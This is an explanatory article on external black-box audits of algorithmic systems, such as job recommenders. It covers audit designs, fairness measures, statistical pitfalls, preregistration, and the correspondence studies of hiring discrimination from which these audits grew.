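# Black-box audits of algorithmic systems: methods, common errors and limits

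## What an external black-box audit is

An external black-box audit is an investigation of an algorithmic system by people who can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. Academics and journalists have used such audits since the early 2010s to study search engines, online shops, advertising systems, face-analysis software and news feeds. The method draws on software testing and on social-science experiments about discrimination.

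Suppose a woman suspects that a job site recommends worse-paid posts to women than to men. She can compare her list with a male friend's. If his jobs pay better, the reason may be his sex, but it may equally be his longer work history, his city or the vacancies he recently clicked on. The code, the model and the training data might show the reason, but they belong to the operator, the company or public body that runs the system, and operators commonly guard them as trade secrets. An outsider can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) formalize this in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*. If A is the algorithm and X the set of possible inputs, the auditor can submit a request x from X and record the answer A(x), as an ordinary user can. The auditor must base any conclusion about A on a limited collection of such pairs.

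Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested China's four largest job boards in this way. They invented applicants whose profiles differed only in gender. A program visited the profiles every two weeks and recorded the recommended jobs, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 percent less, asked for 0.9 percent less experience and came from smaller firms. The job descriptions also contained slightly more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty. The suspicion was right about the direction of the pay gap, but the gap was very small. Two friends comparing screens could not have established either point.

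### Systems, tests and audits

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 studies, defines an algorithmic system as any arrangement of people and machines influenced by at least one algorithm. A job site qualifies even though employers write the advertisements and recruiters choose whom to call. The review defines an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior".

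A test is narrower than an audit. The tester runs the system under specified conditions and compares the result with a requirement fixed beforehand. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a flight-search site whose operator declares that it ranks flights by cost. One results page that lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one disproves the declaration. A single page could not settle the job-site suspicion, because a list of badly paid jobs breaks no rule by itself. The auditor has to run many tests, compare them statistically and judge the result against some expectation of how the site should behave. The audit covers all the work from gaining access to reporting the findings.

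The term "audit" is borrowed here from field experiments on discrimination. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace it to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran such experiments on racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent matched résumés to employers. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company, so Sandvig and colleagues expected auditors to meet organised corporate opposition.

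As for "problematic behavior", Bandy sorted the 62 studies into four kinds:

- Discrimination (21 studies): the system treats or affects people differently because of characteristics such as race, age, sex or location. The job-site suspicion belongs here.
- Distortion (29 studies): the system presents media in a way that obscures an underlying reality, for instance by favouring one political side in search results.
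- Exploitation (5 studies): the system makes improper use of other people's content or of sensitive personal information.
- Misjudgement (7 studies): the system makes wrong predictions or classifications, as when advertisers' data list an unemployed person as a corporate executive.

These categories overlap. A misjudgement about women's skills, for example, may lead to discrimination in what women are shown. Bandy classified each study by its main focus. When two people first applied the scheme independently, they reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they agreed fully only after revising it. The balance between the categories has since shifted. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a review whose current version covers 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024, found that distortion had accounted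 for more than two-thirds of the studies in every year since 2018.

### Who counts as external

By convention, a company carries out a first-party audit on its own product, while a contractor carries out a second-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) requires a third-party auditor to be an independent organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly use "external" for an auditor who is neither employed by nor under contract to the audited body.

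In practice, the labels are applied inconsistently. Raji and colleagues themselves list the 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar as a third-party audit, although Facebook commissioned it from a non-profit. It is better to classify audits by the auditor's contract, because a client who controls publication can influence what the public learns. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, as a case in which the company's role in publication compromised the reporting.

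In an external black-box audit, the auditor is independent of the operator and cannot see the system's code, model or training data. Independent auditors differ in how much they may see. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo a yearly audit by an independent organisation (Article 37) and separately gives outside researchers access to data (Article 40). The operator may also set the terms of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an inquiry into a security breach by OpenAI's agents in which three outside researchers had six days at the company's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. A company's own staff can also test a product as a black box, which is why *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) proposes separate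 names for independent audits with and without internal access.

Some specialists would not call this an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for examinations with formal access that end in a determination such as pass or fail. That restriction makes sense for certification, because an outsider who finds no fault has tested only some of the possible inputs. It is less persuasive when the goal is to expose a fault, and the research literature still uses the word more broadly.

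### Four kinds of black box

Outsiders do not all face the same obstacle. Researchers who test systems for bias distinguish four kinds of black box:

- Output only: the auditor sees results but not what produced them.
- Partly visible input: the auditor can see and change some inputs, while others remain unknown or out of reach.
- Fully visible input: the auditor can observe every input together with the output it produces.
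- Too complex to follow: the system is open to inspection in principle, but no person can understand its workings.

An auditor who has a screenshot of poorly paid vacancies but knows nothing about the user has only the system's output. The list may look extreme because the site is unfair or because the user's profile was unusual, and the auditor cannot tell which from the screenshot.

An auditor can see only part of the input to most personalised websites. On the job site, the auditor can set the applicant's sex, occupation and experience, but the site may also respond to the location of the connection, earlier clicks or recruiters' reactions to the profile. If any of these differs between the male and female accounts, it could produce the gap in pay. Randomly assigning a sex to each profile reduces this risk because it balances the unseen inputs between the sexes on average. The auditor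 still does not know whether the gap would grow or vanish for users with different unseen inputs. The input is much closer to fully visible in a service that receives only a photograph and returns a label, so an audit of that service supports firmer conclusions.

However, controlling a system's inputs does not reveal how it produces its outputs. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney examined 2,184 racially associated names in 2013 and found that Google searches for Black-sounding names brought up far more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) gives two explanations that fit this pattern: deliberate targeting of those names, or a system that responded to users who had searched for them and then clicked on such advertisements. A more elaborate design can narrow down the possible explanations. Zhang and Kuhn attributed most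 of the gap on the Chinese job boards to matching between the text of job advertisements and the gender declared in new résumés, and little of it to what applicants or recruiters did afterwards.

### The terms of a fair comparison

Sex is a *protected attribute* in recruitment, meaning that the law forbids unequal treatment based on it in that setting. A site that doesn't collect applicants' sex may still sort them by it, because first names and career breaks partly indicate it.

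The *treatment* is the one feature the auditor varies on purpose, here the sex stated on the profile. A *confounder* is anything else that differs between the compared groups and could explain the result, such as longer experience on the male profiles. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) had to account for qualifications, because fewer women than men might see an advertisement if fewer women in the audience have the required qualifications. They compared simultaneous advertisements for similar jobs at two companies whose workforces differed in their share of women. Qualifications could not justify the skew that remained on Facebook.

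For n pairs of otherwise identical profiles, the auditor's estimate of the treatment's effect is the average difference in recommended pay:

D = (1/n) × Σ [pay shown to the female profile − pay shown to its male twin]

*Noise* is variation in outputs that appears even when the inputs the auditor controls are identical. If recommended jobs pay 10,000 yuan a month on average, a gap of 0.2 percent is 20 yuan. An auditor can't detect a gap that small from one pair if the difference within a pair varies by chance with a standard deviation of 150 yuan. With 225 independent pairs, the standard error, which is the typical chance error in the average, falls to 150/√225, or 10 yuan, and the auditor can begin to distinguish the gap from noise.

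A *baseline* is the output against which the auditor compares the observed output. Bandy sums this up as the question "compared to what?" Auditors can learn different things from different baselines. Comparison with the male twin's list shows whether the sexes receive different jobs. A list for a profile with no stated sex could show which twin's list differs from the ordinary result, and a plain list of all vacancies by date could show how personalisation changes both twins' lists.

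An *oracle* is a source that gives the correct output for an input. A person can be the oracle for a program that reads handwritten digits. Nobody can say which twenty vacancies a given applicant ought to see. An audit of the job site therefore has to compare groups instead of counting mistakes, and equal lists would not prove that either list was good.

*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment caused the measured difference. *External validity* is the degree to which the finding holds for real users, other times and other settings. Invented twins are good for internal validity but weaker for external validity, because real men and women also differ in their histories and in what they click on. Urman and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can return qualitatively different results in another country because it has different content to choose from.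 The Chinese result therefore cannot replace an audit of a European job site.

An auditor with a sound plan can still make two kinds of error. An *execution error* is a mistake in designing the study or collecting the data, such as recording the men's lists in the morning and the women's at night, after new vacancies have appeared. An *evaluation error* is a mistake in cleaning, analysing or interpreting the data. Suppose the 225 comparisons above came from only five pairs, visited 45 times each. An analyst who treated them as independent would still report a standard error of 10 yuan. If each pair's lists hardly changed between visits, the true standard error would be close to 150/√5, or 67 yuan, and the apparent finding could easily be due to chance.

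### The research designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an internet platform:

- Code audit: researchers obtain the algorithm itself and examine it.
- Noninvasive user audit: users report or share what they saw during normal use.
- Scraping audit: a program sends repeated queries and stores the answers.
- Sock-puppet audit: software operates invented user accounts and records what the system shows them.
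- Crowdsourced audit: researchers recruit people to carry out the tests and pass on the results.

A code audit examines the algorithm's code, so only the other four designs are black-box audits. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading the code would reveal much, because an algorithm may behave harmfully only when it processes particular data. They considered crowdsourcing the most promising design, largely because researchers who used automated programs faced legal risk under American computer-misuse law.

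Later reviewers revised the list. Bandy left out the noninvasive user audit and added the "carrier puppet", an impersonated user whose actions affect the real system and possibly other people. For example, a researcher might buy a real advertisement to see who receives it. Urman and colleagues found that name confusing and called the method "repurposing" instead, because the researcher uses a platform's own functions for a new purpose. They also distinguished scraping from sock puppets by whether the study models a user with particular characteristics or behaviour, rather than by the software involved, because auditors now automate browsers for both.

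| Sandvig and colleagues | Nearest category in Bandy (studies) | Nearest category in Urman and colleagues (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Code audit (4) | Code audit (1) |
| Noninvasive user audit | None | None |
| Scraping audit | Direct scrape (30) | Non-personalised scraping (87) |
| Sock-puppet audit | Sock puppet (12) | Personalised scraping (48) |
| Crowdsourced audit | Crowdsourcing (16) | Crowdsourcing (32) |
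| None | Carrier puppet (3) | Repurposing (10) |
| None | None | Platform-led study (3) |

Some studies used more than one method, so the counts add up to more than the number of studies reviewed. The platform-led studies are not external, because the companies ran the experiments themselves. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) extends the list again with user surveys, audits by end users, and data collection through an API, an interface that lets one program query another.

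In data donation, real users share what a system showed them, using a browser extension or an export of their account data. This method does not fit neatly into these schemes. It extends the noninvasive user audit, but Harpenau and colleagues use "crowdsourced" both for participants who behave as usual and for those who follow a script. The difference matters for the job site. Recruits who all enter the same search on the same day give the auditor some control over the inputs. Donors who share their recommendations show what real women and men receive, but differences in their careers and clicking habits also affect the comparison.

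## The stages of an audit and the mistakes made at each

The computer scientist Tobias Krafft and colleagues divide a black-box analysis into five steps. The auditor chooses a form of access to the system, collects data, cleans them, analyses them and communicates the results. Later steps can rarely correct earlier mistakes. For instance, if the auditor compares lists recorded at different times, no statistical test can make the comparison valid.

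The doctoral dissertation *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Krafft, 2024) presents a process model for people outside computer science, such as patient advocates, consumer groups and regulators, who often know what harm to look for but lack the technical knowledge to run an analysis. Krafft developed and tested the model in several studies from different disciplines.

The five steps assume that the auditor already has a question precise enough to test, and two later models add steps for finding one. In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) ask the auditor to settle the scope, hypothesis, outcome measure, treatment, confounders and baseline before collecting any data. Harpenau and colleagues begin with a "step zero", in which the auditor picks a system and describes the risk.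 The auditor then decides whether the question calls for a causal answer and whether the operator has to help, before choosing the general approach, the measures and the method of data collection.

The two models differ on when to deal with confounders. Harpenau and colleagues leave them until the auditor has chosen a method of data collection. Listing them first is safer because a confounder can rule out a method. An auditor who recruits real jobseekers and only then remembers that work history affects pay can no longer give the women and men identical work histories.

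The table shows typical mistakes in an audit that asks whether a job site recommends worse-paid vacancies to women.

| Stage | Typical mistake | False conclusion | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The auditor asks whether the site is "fair to women" | Any unfavourable difference proves unfairness | Write down which result would count against the hypothesis |
| Baseline | The auditor reports only that 70 percent of jobs shown to women pay below average | The site steers women towards low pay | Calculate the same figure for men and for all vacancies |
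| Access | The auditor queries an API that does not supply the page users see | Women and men receive the same recommendations | Compare a sample of API answers with the page |
| Pilot run | The auditor skips it, and the program reads monthly salaries as yearly ones | Some profiles receive extremely low-paid jobs | Check a sample of the program's readings by hand |
| Data collection | The auditor creates all the male accounts first | The site favours men, when it actually favours older accounts | Draw lots for the order of creation |
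| Cleaning | The auditor deletes vacancies that state no salary | Women and men receive equally paid jobs | Compare the share deleted for each sex |
| Analysis | The auditor tries twenty measures and reports the one with a gap | A chance difference is an effect of sex | Compare the report with the plan registered beforehand |
| Documentation | The auditor keeps no record of the cleaning rules | A second team's different result means that the site has changed | Ask a colleague to reproduce the result from the stored files |
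| Communication | The auditor applies a result for new profiles to all users | Women on the site generally see worse-paid jobs | Compare each claim with the profiles, dates and outcome studied |

### From a suspicion to a hypothesis

Suspicions often arise by chance. Panigutti and colleagues cite users of Booking.com who noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores, tested this by submitting various scores, and publicised the problem. Informal tests like this can uncover a risk that no researcher had thought of. But they seldom control for other explanations, so measuring the risk takes a separate study with a stricter plan.

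Suppose auditors suspect that a German job site treats women worse than men. "Is the site fair to women?" is too vague to test. Fairness might mean equal pay in the recommended jobs, equally many management posts or an equal chance of being found by recruiters. The site's search page, e-mail alerts and homepage could also behave differently from one another. With so many possible comparisons, the auditors are almost certain to find some difference, and no result could count against their suspicion.

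Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, turn a vague risk into a testable one with a *risk scenario*, a short description that answers five questions. The auditors of the job site answer them as follows:

- Who is affected? Jobseekers with a new profile.
- What characterises them? They are women with the same qualifications as male applicants.
- What harm do they experience? The site recommends worse-paid vacancies to them.
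- How is the platform involved? It selects the vacancies in the "Recommended for you" list on the homepage.
- What is the wider effect? Women apply for worse-paid jobs, which widens the pay gap between the sexes.

The audit can test whether the list differs, but not the wider effect, which would require data on applications and hiring. Naming one list also matters because a platform rarely has a single algorithm. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that recommend content in some form.

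Auditors usually think of more scenarios than they can test. Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority by how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and whether the platform already has countermeasures. They reject the common method of multiplying a risk's probability by its severity because a number for damaged self-esteem, for instance, would be arbitrary. The auditors of the job site give the pay scenario high priority because many people use the list and those who never see a vacancy can't apply for it.

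The auditors can now hypothesize that if two new profiles differ only in the stated sex, the first 20 vacancies recommended to the woman will have lower average advertised pay than those recommended to the man. They will measure pay as a yearly full-time salary, using the midpoint when a vacancy gives a range.

The hypothesis still needs a baseline and a criterion. The baseline here is the male twin's list. Without it, the auditors might find that 70 percent of the jobs shown to women pay below average and blame the algorithm, although a few very high salaries can put 70 percent of all vacancies below average. The criterion is the smallest difference that matters, which the auditors set at 500 euros a year. Harpenau and colleagues warn that in a large dataset, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter in practice. Without a criterion, auditors may present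 a gap of 20 euros as a scandal or dismiss a gap of 600 euros as trivial, depending on what they hoped to find.

Finally, the auditors list the confounders and decide how to handle each. Both twins get the same work history, city and type of internet connection. The site requires a first name, so every profile uses "Kim", a name used for both women and men in Germany. No profile clicks on a vacancy.

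### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends first on whether the auditor has an oracle. The auditors have none for the list on the homepage. If the site also marked applicants as "suitable" for a particular vacancy, and a panel of recruiters had judged the same applicants, the auditors could treat the panel's judgement as the correct answer and use a group fairness measure based on it.

One such measure is *separation*. Let Y be 1 if the panel considers an applicant suitable and 0 if not, let Ŷ be 1 if the site marks the applicant as suitable, and let A be the applicant's sex. Separation requires two equalities:

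P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = female) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = male)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = female) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = male)

Suitable women and suitable men must have the same chance of a positive mark, and so must unsuitable women and unsuitable men. If the site gives a positive mark to 60 of 100 suitable women and 80 of 100 suitable men, it violates the first equality. Real systems almost never satisfy such equalities exactly, so the auditor has to decide in advance how much deviation to tolerate. Any bias in the oracle also biases the test. If the recruiters underrate women, a site that copies their judgments will pass.

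*Independence*, also called demographic parity, needs no oracle. It requires only that the site mark the same share of women as of men:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = female) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = male)

Comparing outcomes for all women and all men ignores any difference in qualifications between the groups. A conditional version compares women and men who share a relevant characteristic, such as a degree. Harpenau and colleagues, drawing on legal research, consider this version a useful first step in gathering evidence under EU discrimination law. An auditor has to justify the choice of measure, because a system generally cannot satisfy all the common measures at once.

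A *counterfactual pair* consists of an input and a copy in which the auditor has changed one attribute. The twins on the job site are such pairs. The test compares the two outputs, so it works without an oracle. However, changing only one attribute leaves out others that often vary with it in real life. Women have more career breaks than men, for example, and a pair with identical careers cannot show how the site treats people with breaks. A more elaborate version uses a causal model to adjust everything that depends on sex. This requires data on these dependencies and debatable assumptions about which of them are causal. The auditors of the job site choose the plain pair because their hypothesis concerns only the stated sex.

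In *differential testing*, auditors send the same input to two similar systems and look for disagreements. They could enter one profile on two job sites, or compare a site's current results with last year's. A disagreement does not show which system is wrong, or whether either is, so someone has to examine it. If two sites disadvantaged women in the same way, the test would not detect it.

In *metamorphic testing*, the auditor states how a change in the input should affect the output. For example, adding five years of experience to a profile should not lower the average pay of the recommended jobs. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct pay for either version. If the rule fails for 3 percent of male profiles and 15 percent of female ones, the site probably rewards women's experience less reliably. Some violations will occur by chance, so the auditor again needs a tolerance.

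Auditors can also search for failures. A program repeatedly alters a pair of matched profiles, keeps the changes that widen the gap between the system's outputs for the two, and stops when the gap exceeds a limit. This can prove that a bad case exists, but it does not measure how common such cases are, because the program selects for them. An auditor who reports the search's hit rate as the rate of discrimination makes an evaluation error.

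### Choosing the inputs

An audit can rarely cover every possible input. The auditors of the job site want to include three occupations, three levels of experience and three cities, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. *Pairwise selection* includes every combination of two values at least once, and here that takes only nine profiles:

| | 1 year of experience | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
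| Accountant | Berlin | Hamburg | Munich |
| Sales representative | Hamburg | Munich | Berlin |
| IT technician | Munich | Berlin | Hamburg |

Each occupation appears once with each level of experience and once in each city. Each level of experience also appears once in each city. In the full set of 27 combinations, each of these pairs appears three times. Covering every pair takes at least nine combinations, because the three occupations and three levels of experience alone form nine pairs.

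With a male and a female version of each combination, the auditors need 18 kinds of profile instead of 54. But if the site disadvantages only female accountants with 15 years of experience in Berlin, the auditors will miss it, because the table contains no such profile. Pairwise selection suits a question about the average effect of sex, but an auditor who suspects a particular combination should test it directly.

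### Access and the pilot run

The auditors now choose a form of access. The site offers no API and recommends vacancies only to logged-in users, so the auditors cannot scrape the list without an account. Real users could donate their lists, but their careers would differ, which could affect the vacancies they see. The auditors therefore use sock puppets, which are accounts with invented profiles. They hide the profiles from recruiters and submit no applications, so that no employer wastes time on an invented person.

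Before the main study they do a *pilot run*, a small trial of the whole procedure from creating accounts to calculating the result. With 20 pairs, they find that their program read monthly salaries as yearly ones and that the site blocks accounts created in quick succession. An auditor who finds such faults during the main study has to repair the design after seeing some of the results, and may favour a repair that improves those results. Harpenau and colleagues advise going ahead only if the auditor has adequate solutions to such problems.

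A pilot run also shows how many pairs the study needs. If s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and d the smallest gap that matters, the usual approximation is

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size d at the conventional 5 percent significance level. The pilot run puts s at about 2,500 euros, and the auditors have set d at 500 euros, so n is 196. They decide on 22 pairs for each of the nine profiles, or 198 in total. If they had stopped at 20 pairs in total, they would probably have missed a gap of 500 euros and might have cleared the site by mistake.

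### Preregistration

The auditors could measure average pay, median pay, the highest salary, the share of management posts or the size of the employers. They could calculate each measure for all profiles together and for each of the three occupations, which makes 20 tests. If sex had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Tests on the same lists overlap, so the figure would differ, but it would still be far above 5 percent. An auditor who then reports only the significant result is *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one passes the test. Auditors can do this without intending to deceive, because once the data are in, they can easily find a reason to prefer the measure with the striking result.

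*Preregistration* guards against this. Before the main data collection, the auditor deposits a plan in a registry that records the date and prevents later changes. The plan for the job site contains the hypothesis, the nine profiles, the number of pairs, the main outcome, the cleaning rules, the statistical test and the criterion of 500 euros. It also includes a rule for when to stop collecting data, since checking the result every day and stopping once it is significant creates many chances of a false alarm. The auditor leaves the pilot data out of the result because they were used to write the plan.

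A public plan could warn the operator, who might then change the site or block the auditors' accounts. Some registries solve this by keeping a plan secret until a set date. If the operator redesigns the site during the audit, the auditors have to depart from the plan and explain why. Preregistration shows only that the auditors chose their measure before seeing the results, so the measure may still be a bad one.

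Registering a hypothesis in advance does not rule out exploration. Krafft, Reber and colleagues (2021), in *Crucial Challenges in Large-Scale Black Box Analyses*, describe the difficulties they met in several studies, including one of whether Google showed patients advertisements for unproven stem-cell treatments. They call these studies one-off and exploratory, an approach that is reasonable when nobody yet knows what an outsider will find. An auditor who notices an unexpected pattern should report it as exploratory and test it on new data. If the job-site auditors find that women see smaller employers, for instance, they can register that hypothesis for a second audit.

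### Collecting and cleaning the data

For each pair, the auditors choose at random which twin's account to create first. A program then opens both lists in the same minute. It stores the complete pages as well as the salaries, because the auditors may not be able to obtain the pages again. It also records the time, the connection and the browser version. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a monograph also called *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that online systems often change without notice and leave no record of what users saw.

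Cleaning the data can create or remove a finding. Suppose a man's list contains 15 ordinary jobs at 40,000 euros and five senior jobs at 60,000, while a woman's list contains 19 ordinary jobs and one senior job at the same salaries. The true averages are 45,000 and 41,000 euros. If the senior jobs have no stated salary and the auditor deletes every vacancy without one, both averages become 40,000 and the gap disappears.

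The auditors compare the share of missing salaries for each sex. Their plan also includes a second calculation that estimates the missing salaries from similar vacancies. They convert part-time salaries to full-time ones. When the site blocks one account, they remove its twin too, which leaves 192 complete pairs.

The auditors record every such decision in a log, along with the reason and the program code. Without this log, a second team that found no gap could not tell whether the site had changed or the first team had treated part-time pay differently. Harpenau and colleagues also ask auditors to state how their decisions affected the results, which a list of decisions alone does not show.

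### Analysing and reporting

The auditors calculate one difference per pair and average the 192 differences. The jobs recommended to the women pay 620 euros a year less, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 270 to 970 euros. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But it includes values below 500 euros, so the audit has not established that the gap is as large as the auditors said would matter. They have to report both findings. They might be tempted to lower the criterion to 250 euros at this point, but readers could detect the change from the registered plan.

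Next they check whether the result depends on a debatable choice. When they fill in the missing salaries with estimates, the gap grows to 710 euros. They can also run a *placebo test*, which repeats the analysis where the suspected cause is absent. Harpenau and colleagues describe how Chen and Tsai (2024) studied whether Amazon's recommendations favour products that Amazon sells itself. The researchers used periods when Amazon had run out of a product but an outside seller still offered the identical item. As a placebo, they examined cases in which an outside seller had run out. The equivalent on the job site is a set of pairs in which both profiles are female. A gap of 600 euros within those pairs would mean that something other than sex was causing it.

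The auditors could accurately report that, during the two weeks of the study, new profiles in three occupations and three German cities received recommendations with lower advertised pay when the applicant was listed as female. "Women on the site see worse-paid jobs" would extend this result to users with years of click history. "The site pays women less" would confuse advertised salaries with wages, and "the site deliberately discriminates" would add a motive that the auditors never measured. Auditors who found no gap would also overclaim if they called the whole site fair after examining one list.

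Meßmer and Degeling want the report to let others reproduce the audit and to recommend ways of reducing the harm. The auditors of the job site could recommend that the operator stop using the stated sex to select vacancies, and then repeat the audit to see whether the gap closes. Krafft's dissertation also calls for continuous monitoring by a watchdog, since a single audit soon goes out of date. It concludes that black-box methods cannot overcome some limits. It therefore recommends stronger rights for the people whose data such systems process, suitable interfaces for investigators and legal certainty for auditors.

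## Paired applications, the social-science design audits grew from

The use of twin profiles on the job site grew out of the field experiments on discrimination that gave algorithm audits their name. Riach and Rich (2002), who surveyed these experiments, credit British sociologists with developing the technique in the late 1960s, shortly before the American housing studies.

### From paired testers to paired résumés

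In *paired testing*, two people who differ in one characteristic, such as ethnic origin, apply in person for the same job or flat. The researchers try to make them alike in everything else. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes how testers were prepared for a study of bargaining over new cars. They were all between 28 and 32, had three or four years of higher education and wore similar clothes. They arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script for what they said and how they behaved.

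No two testers are identical, and an employer may respond to a difference the researchers overlooked. The testers also know what the study is about. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) reports that trainers in a prominent series of American job tests told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination". A tester who expects rejection may come across differently in an interview. Testers are also expensive, so these studies use few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

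A *correspondence study* replaces the testers with written applications from invented people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known one, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. For most advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés that suited the job. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They then counted how many applications led to an interview invitation by phone or e-mail.

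Employers called back 9.65 percent of the 2,435 applications with white names and 6.45 percent of the 2,435 with Black names. An applicant would need about eight more years of experience to make up the 3.2-percentage-point gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names, and chance could easily explain the smaller increase. According to Metaxa and colleagues, the study later inspired Latanya Sweeney's test of Google's advertisements.

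### Why a random name supports a causal claim

For application i, let Yᵢ(W) be 1 if the employer would call back an applicant with a white name and 0 if not. Let Yᵢ(B) be the same for a Black name. The effect of the name on that application is Yᵢ(W) − Yᵢ(B), which nobody can observe, because the employer receives the application under only one name. The researchers can still estimate the average effect:

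average of [Yᵢ(W) − Yᵢ(B)] ≈ callback rate for white names − callback rate for Black names

The estimate works because researchers assign names to résumés at random, which balances everything else between the two groups on average. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, résumés with white names averaged 7.86 years of experience and those with Black names averaged 7.83. Ordinary employment records lack this balance because employers know things about real applicants that researchers don't.

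If all callbacks were independent, the standard error of the 3.2-point gap would be about 0.8 points, so a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But four applications to the same employer may succeed or fail together. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the gap remained significant when they allowed callbacks to be correlated among applications with the same employer or first name.

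These studies showed that the applicants' names affected callbacks. They did not measure job offers or wages, and they could not cover jobs that people find through acquaintances.

### How discrimination varies between employers

Four applications reveal very little about any one employer. About 83 percent of the advertisements in the 2004 study produced no callback. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the racial gap in callbacks did not differ significantly between industries, but with so few callbacks they could have missed real differences.

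Kline, Rose and Walters designed the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) to compare companies. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American firms, choosing up to 125 vacancies per firm, each in a different county. Most vacancies received four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

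White names therefore had a 9 percent advantage, compared with 50 percent in the earlier study. The ratio exaggerates the contrast, because employers responded to far more of the applications this time. In percentage points, the gap fell from 3.2 to about 2. An auditor should report both the ratio and the percentage-point gap, since either alone can mislead.

The gap differed greatly between firms. To measure this, the researchers had to separate real differences from noise:

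variance of the measured gaps = variance of the true gaps + variance due to chance

With 500 applications per group and a contact rate of 24 percent, the standard error of one firm's gap would be about 2.7 percentage points if contacts were independent. That exceeds the average gap, so a ranking of firms by their raw gaps would partly reflect chance. After adjusting for chance, Kline and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the true gaps at 1.9 points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. But most of the others showed mild discrimination, and the data were consistent with all 108 firms favouring white names at least slightly.

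Testing 108 firms separately at the 5 percent level to find which ones discriminate would flag about five even if none did. Kline and colleagues instead limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged firms to 5 percent. They flagged 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one is likely to be a mistake.

Employers contacted men and women equally often overall, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The true gap in contact rates varied across firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A study that pooled all the firms would have missed these differences. The job-site auditors could also miss them if the site favoured women in one occupation and men in another.

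### The unequal-variance objection

Researchers cannot tell why employers respond differently just by assigning names at random. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that a correspondence study can produce a gap in responses even if employers consider the two groups equally good on average and hold them to the same standard.

A résumé shows only some of what makes a good worker. Suppose the unobserved part of an applicant's quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. An employer calls back applicants whose total quality exceeds a fixed standard, so the cut-off for unobserved quality falls as the résumé gets stronger.

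| Cut-off for unobserved quality | Share of group A above it | Share of group B above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (weak résumé) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1.5 (strong résumé) | 93.3% | 84.1% |

The study would seem to show discrimination against A if the résumés were weak and against B if they were strong, even though the employer applies the same standard to everyone.

The same mechanism can hide real discrimination. Suppose the employer deducts 0.75 from every applicant in group B. With the weak résumé, these applicants now need an unobserved quality of 2.25, which is 1.5 of their standard deviations above the mean. Only 6.7 percent reach it, the same share as in group A, so the study would show no gap. Heckman (1998) warned in *Detecting Discrimination* that such studies can find discrimination where there is none and can also hide real discrimination.

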